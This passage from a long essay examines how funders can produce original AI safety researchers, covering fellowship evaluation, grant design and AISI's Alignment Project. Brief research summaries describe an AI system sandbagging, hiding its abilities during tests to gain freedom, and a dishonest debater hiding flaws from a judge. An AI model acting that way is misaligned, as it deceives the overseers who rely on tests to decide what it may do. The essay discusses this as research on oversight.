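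Even a perfect survey would not show what a programme changed. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done that season without it. Twenty-four per cent said they would have done independent alignment research alone and 13% with a mentor, so at least 37% were already on their way into the field. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something else, and some of them would probably have moved into AI safety later.

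MATS also asked earlier alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have come for free. MATS then cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which let it admit about 18 more people. Alumni answered after learning how valuable the programme was, and the sample excluded anyone who could not afford to attend. Still, a large part of the stipend evidently went to people who would have come without it, and mentors, offices and housing may have mattered more.

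Several programmes can also count the same person. MATS lists Apollo Research among its successes, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says the company almost certainly would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni. Both programmes claim a founder of Leap Labs, a smaller company. When ARENA recruited for its first course of 2026, it cited alumni who had gone on to MATS and other fellowships. Someone who takes that route and then joins a safety team appears in at least two programmes' results.

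Both claims may be true, since the founders may have needed both the camp and MATS to start Apollo. But a donor who adds the claims together would count one company twice. To find the cost of the company, the donor would have to add up what both programmes spent.

Hiring rates are also harder to interpret for fellowships run by AI companies, such as Anthropic's, because the same company selects, trains and hires the fellows. A high rate may just mean that the company uses the fellowship as a long, well-paid trial for job candidates.

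### Comparing the last in with the first out

A programme could learn much more by following the applicants it nearly accepted. At MATS, the applicants who narrowly get an offer from a mentor are probably very similar to those who narrowly miss out. If those who got offers do much better over the next few years, the fellowship is the most likely reason.

Economists use a more formal version called a regression discontinuity design, which needs a score and a cut-off. People with higher scores usually do better later, but the improvement should be gradual, because someone who scores 71 is hardly different from someone who scores 70. If only people with 71 or more get in, and success rises suddenly between 70 and 71, the programme must have caused the jump.

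For a fair comparison, MATS would have to define the two groups, admitted applicants and those who narrowly missed out, before anyone knew the results. Researchers who didn't know who had been admitted could then search public records for everyone after one, three and five years, so that nobody dropped out of the study by ignoring a survey. People who turned down an offer would have to stay in the admitted group. Otherwise the study would compare everyone who narrowly missed out with only the keenest of those who got in.

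With 60 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference in careers, such as 80% of fellows and 57% of the others ending up in AI safety. Five cohorts of that size would be enough to detect a difference between 80% and 70%. Refine's five participants were too few to measure originality, and this study would also need far more people to do so.

Many of the people MATS rejects will attend another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next best choice and understate the effect of fellowships as a whole. It would also describe only borderline applicants, who may gain more or less than the strongest ones. But a donor deciding whether to pay for 20 more places should care most about borderline applicants.

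Researchers have made such comparisons in medicine. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011) compared applicants on either side of the cut-off for NIH fellowships. The fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%. Counting only the winners' publications would have made the fellowship seem far more effective, since they would have published most of that work without it.

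Another study found a much larger effect. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could do research at the NIH instead of serving in the armed forces, and far more applied than could get in. In *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (2021), Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness followed the careers of 3,075 doctors who applied between 1965 and 1975. They compared those who attended with similar applicants who passed the first round of selection but not a later one. Doctors who attended were twice as likely to go into research afterwards. They also kept the style of research they had learned there, which linked laboratory work to patients, and many later taught it.

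These results support the idea that a period of research among good scientists can redirect a career. But the doctors usually stayed for two or three years, whereas a MATS fellow spends 12 weeks in the main programme and up to another year in an extension. The doctors also took on their teachers' way of working, which is good evidence that mentors pass on their taste but much weaker evidence that they produce researchers whose taste differs from their own.

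### The price of an original researcher

A funder can combine these uncertainties in one sum:

cost per original researcher = cost per participant ÷ (share who stay in the field × share who would not have come anyway × share who open a research direction)

The cost per participant is the easiest part to estimate. In summer 2026 each MATS fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power, plus housing, meals, travel and help from a research manager. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $3,382,029 for two cohorts, the second in winter 2024–25, and a further $2,321,550 for the second cohort's research expenses. If half of the first sum went to the second cohort, and MATS admitted the 80 fellows it expected, Open Philanthropy paid about $50,000 per fellow. Other donors also contributed, so the full cost was probably higher.

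The table below uses MATS's own figure of 80% for the share who stay, which is generous because few alumni reply to surveys. The other two shares are assumptions. The second column shows the cost of adding one researcher of any kind, and the last three show the cost of adding an original one.

| Share of fellows who would not have come anyway | Cost per additional researcher | If 10% open a direction | If 1% do | If 0.1% do |
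|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $125,000 | $1.25m | $12.5m | $125m |
| 25% | $250,000 | $2.5m | $25m | $250m |
| 10% | $625,000 | $6.25m | $62.5m | $625m |

The cost rises fivefold from the top row to the bottom and 100-fold from left to right. Saving a fifth of a programme's budget on housing and stipends would cut the cost per original researcher by a fifth, while raising the last share from 0.5% to 1% would halve it. The programmes report fellows' satisfaction to a tenth of a point but publish no estimate of how many fellows open a new direction.

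The eight research directions described earlier came from a field that had about 600 full-time technical workers in 2025, or one direction for every 75 people. That rate is too low because the list leaves out some directions, and too high because the worker count leaves out everyone who joined the field and left. For researchers in general, a rough guess near 1% seems reasonable, which puts the cost at $12.5m to $62.5m.

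At the same 1%, an original researcher from AI Safety Camp would cost much less, $1.2m to $3m. This is based on Arb's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000, which already accounts for people who leave or would have come anyway. But the camp works with people at an earlier stage than MATS does, so the total should also include the cost of the courses, fellowships or training grants that many of them will need before they can do independent research.

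The formula can also mislead because its three shares depend on one another. People who will open new directions may be unusually determined, and so unusually likely to enter the field without help. Wentworth and Kosoy did their original work without a fellowship. If a quarter of all fellows needed the fellowship to enter the field, but only a tenth of the original ones did, the cost at a 1% rate would rise from $25m to $62.5m. The opposite could be true of outsiders such as Adam Shai, who might never have moved from neuroscience without funding.

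The formula also leaves out speed. A fellowship may bring someone into the field two years before she would have entered on her own. The formula assigns no value to this because she would have come anyway, but two extra years could matter a great deal to people who expect dangerous AI systems soon.

Spending by the Long-Term Future Fund provides a crude check on the table without assuming any shares. The fund spent about $35m in total and funded one of the eight directions, Wentworth's. If that was its only such success, the cost was $35m. If it also funded two that the list misses, the cost was about $12m each. These figures agree with the middle of the table, but that may be a coincidence, because the fund had many other purposes and Wentworth might have carried on without its money.

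Whether $25m is a good price depends on what a direction is worth. If 50 people work on it for five years at $80,000 a year each, their salaries come to $20m, so finding the idea would cost about as much as pursuing it. The $25m also pays for around 500 fellowships, and most of those fellows do useful work on existing directions. A funder who values that work should count only part of the $25m as the cost of the original researcher. At a rate of 0.1%, finding that researcher would cost $250m and pay for 5,000 fellowships, about twice as many as the whole field will complete in 2026.

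## Do the terms of a grant change how original the work is?

The cost of an original researcher depends partly on whom a funder picks, but it may also depend on the terms of the grant. The same person might start a new line of research on one kind of grant but make low-risk extensions of existing work on another. If so, funders could get more original work from the people they already support by changing how long grants last and what they require in return.

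### Why a short grant favours safe work

Suppose a researcher is planning her next three years. If she extends somebody else's direction, she will write one useful paper a year. She could instead spend the first year exploring a new idea and publish nothing that year. The idea has a 20% chance of working, and she will know by the end of the year whether it does. If it works, two more years will open a direction worth 30 ordinary papers. If it fails, she will return to safe work and write two papers in the time left.

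Exploring is therefore worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 papers on average, compared with three for the safe plan. Because she can go back after a year, exploring is worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. With a chance of success *p*, it is worth 30*p* + 2(1 − *p*) papers on average, which is more than three whenever *p* is above about 4%.

Now suppose her funder gives one-year grants and renews only those that have produced a paper. She loses her income after the first year even if the idea works, because she has no paper yet, only her own word that it does. She should choose the safe plan even if she cares only about the value of her research.

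| Terms | Average value if she explores | Average years of pay if she explores |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grant, renewed only after a paper | 0 papers | 1 |
| One-year grant, with half of those who have no paper renewed | 3.8 papers | 2 |
| Three-year grant | 7.6 papers | 3 |

The safe plan gives a researcher three papers and three years of pay under any of these grant terms. A funder who renews half the people who have no results makes exploring slightly better for the field, but a researcher with rent to pay would still avoid exploring. Wentworth's Alice leaves the field and his Bob stays for much the same reason.

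Three years of funding only partly solves the problem. If the idea fails, she comes to her next review with two papers while a cautious colleague has three, and a funder who counts papers will prefer the colleague. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso concluded that a contract meant to encourage exploration should tolerate early failure and reward later success. The later reward matters because a funder cannot easily tell a year of honest exploration from a year of doing very little.

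Florian Ederer and Manso tested this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Their participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could keep adjusting a plan that worked tolerably well or try other locations, one of which was much more profitable. About 80% of those paid only for profits in the last ten rounds ended up at the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for profits throughout. In another version, players who could be dropped halfway through for poor results explored less. Ederer and Manso assigned the terms at random, so the terms caused the difference. However, a game with a known best answer is very different from research.

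### Scientists with a longer leash

The best evidence from working scientists concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American foundation that supports biomedical researchers at universities. It funds people rather than projects. In the 1990s its investigators got five years of support, could change subject and could usually expect at least one renewal. Most of their peers depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which asked for specific aims in advance and was much less tolerant of failure.

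In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on the NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records made them plausible HHMI appointees. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that scientists who had always been more productive would not inflate the result.

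HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. Their papers used newer subject terms and moved further from the investigators' earlier topics. They also published 35% more papers that, after adjusting for the papers' age, had fewer citations than their least-cited work from before their appointment.

HHMI chose these people for their promise, however, so its committee may have picked scientists who were about to do something remarkable anyway. Azoulay and colleagues thought the flops counted against this, since people who were merely rising stars should have failed less often. That is only partly convincing, because the investigators published 39% more papers in total and 35% more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that reached the top 1% rose by about 40%, which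 could reflect bolder choices or better scientists. Talent alone is less likely to explain the change of topic, although a committee that likes ambition may pick people who are already inclined to try new topics. HHMI also gave its investigators more money, so the study cannot separate the effect of the terms from the effect of the budget.

In a later study, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics how hypothetical grants of randomly chosen size and length would change their research. Because the grants differed only in these terms, the study could isolate their effect, but only on what researchers said they would do. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Most of the effects were small, and researchers would give up very little money to get more time. The result for tenure fits the model above,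 since a tenured professor whose idea fails still has a salary. Hardly anyone in AI safety has tenure, so a three-year grant might change less there than HHMI's results suggest.

### First grants and near misses

HHMI appointed established scientists, whereas most AI safety funders want to help newcomers. Several studies have compared young scientists who narrowly won a first grant with those who narrowly missed one.

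Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used review scores from the main Dutch programme for young scientists to compare applicants who narrowly won a €250,000 early-career grant with those who narrowly missed it. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much money in later grants, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years later (28% against 19%). But the grant made no visible difference to how much they published or how often other scientists cited them.

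Part of the gap opened because only 40% of losers applied for the next grant up, compared with 59% of winners. Of all losers, 10% won that grant, compared with 26% of all winners. If losers had applied as often as winners and still succeeded one time in four, about 15% would have won. The rest of the gap came from winners succeeding more often when they applied. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell rejected applicants how close they came, which costs nothing.

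Narrowly missing a grant might even help some people. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed 561 young scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant and 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by about 13 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the losers' papers over the next five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. The losers had also each received $290,000 less in NIH money.

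The obvious explanation for the losers' better results is that the weaker scientists among them had dropped out. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had shrunk equally, and the losers still came out ahead. But losers may decide whether to reapply partly based on how well their recent work is going. For example, two identical groups, 100 winners and 100 losers, might each include 50 people who are about to do excellent work. If all the winners reapply, but only the 50 excellent losers and 25 of the other losers do, then two-thirds of the returning losers will be excellent, compared with half of the winners, even if losing didn't improve anyone's work.

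Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) think something like this happened. They repeated both analyses on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Rejected scientists who reapplied had the better citation record, but the difference disappeared when the comparison included people who never reapplied. One reviewer of their paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, thought that the Austrian funder alone was driving the setback effect. The advantage of early winners appeared across more funders but was small near the cut-off, where 20% of winners and 18% of losers got later funding.

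British medical grants show a similar pattern. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) found that an early award led to more research income later but made no overall difference to academic output, though women who won improved their citations compared with women who lost.

These studies count papers and citations, so they could have missed grants leading people to new topics. Even so, an ordinary first grant seems to affect who stays in science and who gets the next grant more than it affects the quality of the work. The contrast with HHMI may be due to its terms, its choice of people, or its investigators' existing knowledge of how to run a research programme. None of this research has tested giving beginners support that lasts as long as HHMI's.

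### What AI safety funders offer

Nearly all support for individuals in AI safety is short by the standards of biomedicine. The NIH grants in Wang and colleagues' study averaged $1.3m over five years, and those were the more restrictive kind. The average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund would pay an $80,000 salary for about six months. A MATS fellow gets 12 weeks of support and perhaps a further year, and America's AI Forge programme pays university teams for one year.

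Longer support for individuals is rare. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship, now paused, could cover five years of a doctorate. Donors do make multi-year grants to organisations, so the usual way for a researcher to get several secure years is to take a job at one.

A job usually comes with a research direction. According to yams and colleagues, most small safety organisations exist to pursue one Connector's vision and hire people to help carry it out, so they have very little demand for a second Connector. Most organisations would make an exception only for someone experienced whose ideas had already proved influential. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another big thinker, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people "don't actually have very good ideas". Founding an organisation may therefore be the closest thing in AI safety to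 an HHMI appointment, since founders can choose their own direction, although they also have to handle payroll and fundraising.

Calls for proposals also steer people, though some leave room for new ideas. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety and expected to spend about $40m. Most were existing lines of experimental work, such as testing whether developers can control an untrustworthy model, but the list also included theory and new "moonshots" aimed at aligning superintelligence. Applicants began with a statement of at most 300 words, which is quick to write and to read. That is enough to propose another experiment on a known problem, but someone with an unfamiliar problem must also explain the problem in the same space.

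A list of topics also limits what people do after they win a grant. Owain Evans's group came across emergent misalignment while studying something else. Researchers who owe a funder a specific set of results have a reason to dismiss an unexpected finding like this as a distraction. Letting grantees change topics without permission would remove that reason at no cost to the funder.

### Why funders might want fewer new ideas

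In early 2024, funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within a relatively small number of promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. MATS inferred that these funders would rather support independent researchers who work as Iterators. The interviews were anonymous, and funders may have changed their minds since money became more plentiful. But this preference seems the opposite of what one would expect from people hoping to find original researchers.

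Favouring familiar directions makes more sense given how little time assessors have. Suppose a grantmaker needs two hours to judge a proposal in a direction she knows and 20 hours to understand a new agenda. In 200 hours she can assess 100 familiar proposals and fund the best 20, or assess ten new agendas. If one new agenda in 50 succeeds, she has about an 18% chance of seeing a success among her ten, and she may fail to recognise it. A successful new direction would have to be worth about 100 of the funded familiar projects to be an equally good use of her time. A direction that eventually occupies 50 people for five years could be worth that much, but only if those people would otherwise have done something much less useful.

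Much familiar work also remained to be done. One reader of the MATS findings suggested that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably taken the easiest problems. A member of the MATS team replied that each existing agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and money, and compared the field to physics when, as Paul Dirac put it, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work.

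The comparison with quantum mechanics supports the funders' case only if AI safety already has an equivalent theory. Lesser physicists had so much to do because Heisenberg, Schrödinger and Dirac had just supplied a theory that worked. People who call AI safety pre-paradigmatic think it still lacks one, and if they are right, adding researchers to existing research directions would not produce it.

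The preference also causes more trouble when funders share it. One funder can reasonably leave speculative agendas to others, but if they all do, a newcomer with a new idea has nobody to ask for funding. Applicants will learn to present whatever they want to do as a contribution to a listed topic, and some will come to believe that it is one. Another reader objected to relying at all on what existing organisations want. The reader thought that asking them how many Connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

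Lists of favoured directions also go out of date. AI control was a new agenda when Redwood Research began to develop it, and two years later Open Philanthropy invited proposals on it. A funder that supported only listed topics would have had no part in creating that agenda. Funders could keep the advantages of a list while reserving a fixed share of their money and their assessors' hours for proposals that fit nowhere on it. The reserved hours matter more, because assessors will otherwise keep putting off unfamiliar proposals.

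### What freedom costs

Long, unconditional support also has drawbacks. Five years at $80,000 a year costs $400,000, nearly as much as ten average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, and a funder who chooses badly can do little about it until the money runs out.

The researcher may also stay with a failing idea too long. In the example above, much of the advantage of exploring comes from stopping when the idea fails. If she spends all three years on it instead, the value of the plan falls from 7.6 papers to 6, and four times out of five she ends with nothing. Real agendas probably have lower chances of success, and then persisting loses more. At a 5% chance, exploring is worth 3.4 papers if she stops in time and 1.5 if she doesn't, which is half the value of the safe plan.

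People working alone have trouble noticing that an idea has failed. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors tend to anchor on their first ideas more than Iterators do, and they correct this mainly by arguing with other researchers. Many Connectors build theories of dangerous AI that no current experiment can test, so criticism is almost the only feedback they get. Theorists who do not explain such theories in terms others can follow tend to face repeated rejection, which makes it harder for them to contribute and improve. An independent researcher on a long grant could spend years in this position even if everyone treated her fairly.

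Isolation probably harms newcomers most, since the dismissals of 1933 hurt German students much more than the professors who stayed. HHMI's investigators chose their own questions but were not isolated, because they ran laboratories in university departments, with students, seminars and rivals who read their papers. An AI safety funder who offers five years of salary to someone working at home gives that person the same freedom but not the contact with other researchers.

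Funders could pay for a desk among other researchers and for regular time with two or three critics who disagree with the grantee. The critics would need to have no say in whether the funding continues, so that the grantee could tell them in month ten that her idea was failing. She would also have to believe that they had no say, and telling her so might not be enough. AFFINE's participants kept looking for a hidden standard even after the organisers told them there was none.

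## Can money draw established scientists from other fields?

An established scientist already has much of what a newcomer on a long grant lacks, such as colleagues, students, rivals and often a permanent salary. A funder who persuades her to work on AI safety pays for her time and her assistants, but not for her decades of training. But she has to be willing to change subjects for the money, and whatever made her original in her old field has to help her in the new one.

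### The price of changing subject

Elasticity is economists' measure of how strongly supply responds to price. If pay rises by 10% and 5% more people offer to do the work, the elasticity is 0.5. Kyle Myers, who also ran the survey on hypothetical grants, studied how scientists' choice of topic responds to money. He used NIH calls for proposals that each set aside about $2m to $3m for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. For each call, he looked at which scientists applied and how close their earlier papers were to its subject.

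Most applicants were already working on something similar to the grant's topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile, and that the size of the grant mattered much less. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4m to change her topic by 30%, more than any common NIH grant pays. Competitions would have to offer even more, because a scientist with a one in five chance of winning $4m can expect only $800,000. A funder who knows whom it wants might therefore do better to make her a firm offer.

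Scientists who won the targeted grants changed what they published. Myers compared them with applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits, so the grants probably caused the change. The effect faded after four to five years. A safety funder could likewise get several good papers from an outsider before she returned to her old subject.

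In *The Elasticity of Science*, the published version of the study, Myers (2020) found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than repay the extra cost. His estimates come from biomedicine, where changing subject can require new equipment and retrained staff. A mathematician would have less to replace, though she would still have to learn a new literature and might lose her standing in her old field.

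Myers knew of no grant meant solely to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. A safety funder could offer one cheaply by paying a professor's salary for a year of reading and regular conversations with safety researchers, without requiring a paper at the end.

### When the money goes into pay

Extra research money can also raise the pay of people who would have done the work anyway. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was related to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, points out that mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence,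 got no such raises. This makes it more likely that the spending caused the other wages to rise.

The elasticity determines how much of a budget increase goes to hiring more researchers and how much goes to raising pay. If a field spends its whole budget on equal salaries and the elasticity is *e*, then doubling the budget multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(*e*/(1 + *e*)).

| Elasticity | Extra researchers when the budget doubles | Rise in pay |
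|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 78% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 78% | 12% |

Goolsbee studied scientists in general, and a country cannot quickly train more of them. AI safety is small and can recruit from much larger fields, so its supply of researchers should be more elastic. The exception is people who know how to train and study large AI models, because AI companies also want to hire them.

Those companies have paid extraordinary sums. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m. The *New York Times* reported that Meta hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250m over four years. That is $62.5m a year, enough to pay about 780 safety researchers $80,000 each. Such offers are very rare, but OpenAI's stock compensation in 2025 averaged about $1.5m per employee, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

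No charity can win a bidding war at these salaries. If one safety group raises its salaries, it may mostly attract staff from other safety groups, which then have to pay more or lose people. Goolsbee found that government funding had the same effect on firms that received none of it.

A funder faces less competition for economists and pure mathematicians, whose main alternative is usually a professor's salary. If the grant goes through their university, they can keep their tenure and spend part of the week on safety. Myers and Tham's survey suggested that long grants are also more likely to encourage risky work among researchers with tenure. However, the researchers who are cheapest to hire may have the skills least related to current AI systems.

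### After the NIH doubled its budget

Scientists also have reason to worry about how long a surge in funding will last. The US Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $13.6bn to $27bn, and then let it stagnate. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers because they expected more grants, so applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing. The success rate for applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006.

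The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen described in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008) how young researchers who had won their first independent grants during the boom had to seek renewals after it ended, against many more competitors. Biomedicine's problems with young scientists began before the doubling, though. IFP, an American think tank, reports that the average age of the NIH's lead investigators rose from 39 to 51 between 1980 and 2008, and most of those years fell outside the boom.

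Multi-year grants make the end of a funding boom worse. Suppose an agency pays for four-year grants in yearly instalments, and its budget has grown by 15% a year for some time. If the budget then stays flat, the agency has already promised most of next year's money to existing grantees and can fund new grants only with the money from expiring ones. It awarded those expiring grants when its budget was much smaller, so the number of new grants falls by 34% in one year.

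Manifund expects spending on AI safety to more than triple in 2026. If donors then stop increasing their gifts, people who have just moved into the field will be the first to find new grants scarce. A donor can reduce the harm by setting aside the full cost of each grant when awarding it, so that later instalments don't use up money for new applicants. This would also give a cautious professor a better reason to leave a subject in which she can already raise funds.

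### When success carries over

Yudkowsky doubts that visible genius in a field with quick feedback carries over to alignment, while Wentworth thinks physicists can see ways to attack problems that other people can't solve. The history of biology has examples that support both views, including the chemist Linus Pauling, whose work supports each in turn.

In the 1930s Warren Weaver, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's science programme, used its money to bring physicists and chemists into biology. Robert Kohler's history *Partners in Science* (1991) describes how Weaver encouraged Linus Pauling, already famous for his work on chemical bonds, to turn to biological molecules. With the foundation's funding, Pauling began to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. His work opened new lines of research in biology. In 1949 he and his colleagues showed that people with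 sickle-cell anaemia have an abnormal form of haemoglobin, and two years later his group worked out the alpha helix, one of the basic shapes of proteins.

Weaver's programme also paid for the physicist Max Delbrück to go to California in 1937, where he helped found the genetics of viruses that infect bacteria. But Delbrück had co-written a paper on the physics of mutation two years earlier, so the fellowship supported an interest he already had.

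Pauling later became convinced that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds and prolong the lives of cancer patients. Controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for cancer. In his work on proteins, Pauling could test a proposed structure against X-ray measurements. Testing whether a vitamin prolongs life requires following similar groups of patients for a long time, and Pauling had relied on weaker comparisons with past patients. As Yudkowsky would expect, Pauling's brilliance did not protect him from error when feedback was slow.

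Some evidence from larger samples suggests that outsiders can do well in a new field. *Toward a more scientific science* (*Science*, 2018) reports that after a superstar scientist dies, people who had not been active in the star's field enter it, and their papers are disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Nobody paid these outsiders to switch, so they probably had ideas already. The result suggests that established figures can keep good newcomers out. A funder might counter this by giving outsiders money that the field's leaders do not control.

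Two encouraging cases in AI safety are Daniel Murfet, the mathematician behind the use of singular learning theory in alignment, and Adam Shai, who came from neuroscience. Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, spent two years at OpenAI from 2022. He designed a watermark for language models' text, a hidden statistical signal that would let someone with the key tell that a machine had written it. Other researchers were developing similar methods, and watermarking became an active research area, though it addresses misuse more than alignment. All three researchers found problems to which they could apply mathematics they already knew.

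### The first 60 grants of the Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is now testing the idea on a larger scale. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project to fund researchers from many disciplines, including people who had never worked on alignment. Research Connect's notice of the call, *AISI Alignment Project*, lists complexity theory, economic theory and cryptography among the project's priorities. AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates.

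The project began with just over £15m. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12m that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

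The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and averaged £450,000 if the whole £27m went to these projects. AISI also offers computing power and an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. Hundreds of academics will therefore at least apply for sums far below Myers's $4m, which partly answers the first question.

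However, they may have changed subject by much less than 30%. Eva Silverstein, one of the grantees, is a physicist known for string theory, the field Yudkowsky wished more people would leave for alignment. She and a colleague had already developed a method for training AI systems that borrows from the physics of energy conservation. The grant pays for her and Surya Ganguli to test whether this method makes the results of training more predictable. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. If so, AI companies may want the method whether or not it makes AI safer.

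The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris also brought their own tools. They are leading experts in mechanism design, which studies how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. In September 2026, seven months after AISI announced the awards, they and Andrew Koh released a first paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They treat an AI system as an agent whose abilities and aims are both unknown, and assume that it can hide an ability during a test but cannot fake one it lacks.

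One of their examples concerns sandbagging, where an AI system deliberately does badly on a test. A developer tests the system and then decides what to let it do. If more capable systems have aims closer to hers, she can give more freedom to those that show more ability. A capable system then gains nothing by pretending to be weak, and she does as well as if she had known everything about it from the start. If more capable systems have worse aims, she would want to restrict them most, which gives them a reason to hide their abilities. The best she can do then is give every system the same permissions, and testing does not help her choose them.

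The result is clear and has a practical implication, because AI companies often decide how to release a model partly based on tests. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples oversimplified and the paper preliminary. The paper could start a research direction if other people test its predictions on real models or use it to design evaluations, but after a month or two nobody can know whether they will.

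Other grants have funded work closer to what AI companies already do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines a method of teaching models good behaviour at an intermediate stage of training. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had written about this method earlier in the year. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving both funded the work, so each could count it among its results.

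The UK AI Security Institute expected to open a second funding round in summer 2026. By August, *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to make other academic grants. CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project* describes one-year grants of $165,000, with a possible second year, to teams drawing on game theory, statistics and physics. If a five-year NIH grant often fails to change a scientist's direction permanently, a one-year grant will probably fail more often.

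### What complexity theorists have added to debate

The most detailed evidence of what outsiders can do comes from research on debate between AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, proposed the method in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. They drew on complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, so complexity theorists could recognise the questions at once.

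A dishonest debater can make a long argument whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy for some kinds of argument. Alice, the first debater, supports her claim with a list of smaller claims. Bob, the second, can pick one to examine further, or object that her argument depends too heavily on every detail being right. Alice loses if his objection is correct. Otherwise she has to break down the claim Bob picked, and they continue until the claims are small enough for a person to check.

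Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a question support her, and claims that 66 do. If most don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she had claimed only 50 papers, one false claim would be enough to overturn her majority, and Bob might have just a one in 50 chance of picking it. The rules forbid her from relying on such a narrow majority.

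If Bob has a one in four chance at each level of the argument, he will reach a false claim at the bottom of three levels about once in 64 attempts. After 191 attempts, he has a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything at the bottom would mean examining about 970,000 small claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that can only ask human judges questions can do fundamentally better.

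They obtained these results by recognising that a condition from earlier work on debate was equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already understood. Wentworth credits physicists with this ability to notice a familiar structure in a new problem. One of the paper's lead authors is paid from a Coefficient Giving grant to Aaronson, so money given to an eminent outsider also supported a younger one.

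Two other papers from 2026 brought in more theorists. Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers worked with researchers at AISI and Google DeepMind on *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that for a calculation with a million elementary steps, a judge needs to read at most 23 bits of the debate transcript if the debaters argue perfectly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that has to prove its answer, for calculations that can tolerate some errors in human judgement.

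These papers are stronger evidence that outsiders can contribute than that money attracted them, since a good problem and interesting collaborators may have been enough. They also mostly extend a research direction that people in the field had started. Chen and colleagues come closest to starting a new one, because they question whether debate needs two sides. Wentworth would object that everyone involved had chosen a problem they could make progress on. His example, Bob, also works on debate.

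### Who answers other open calls

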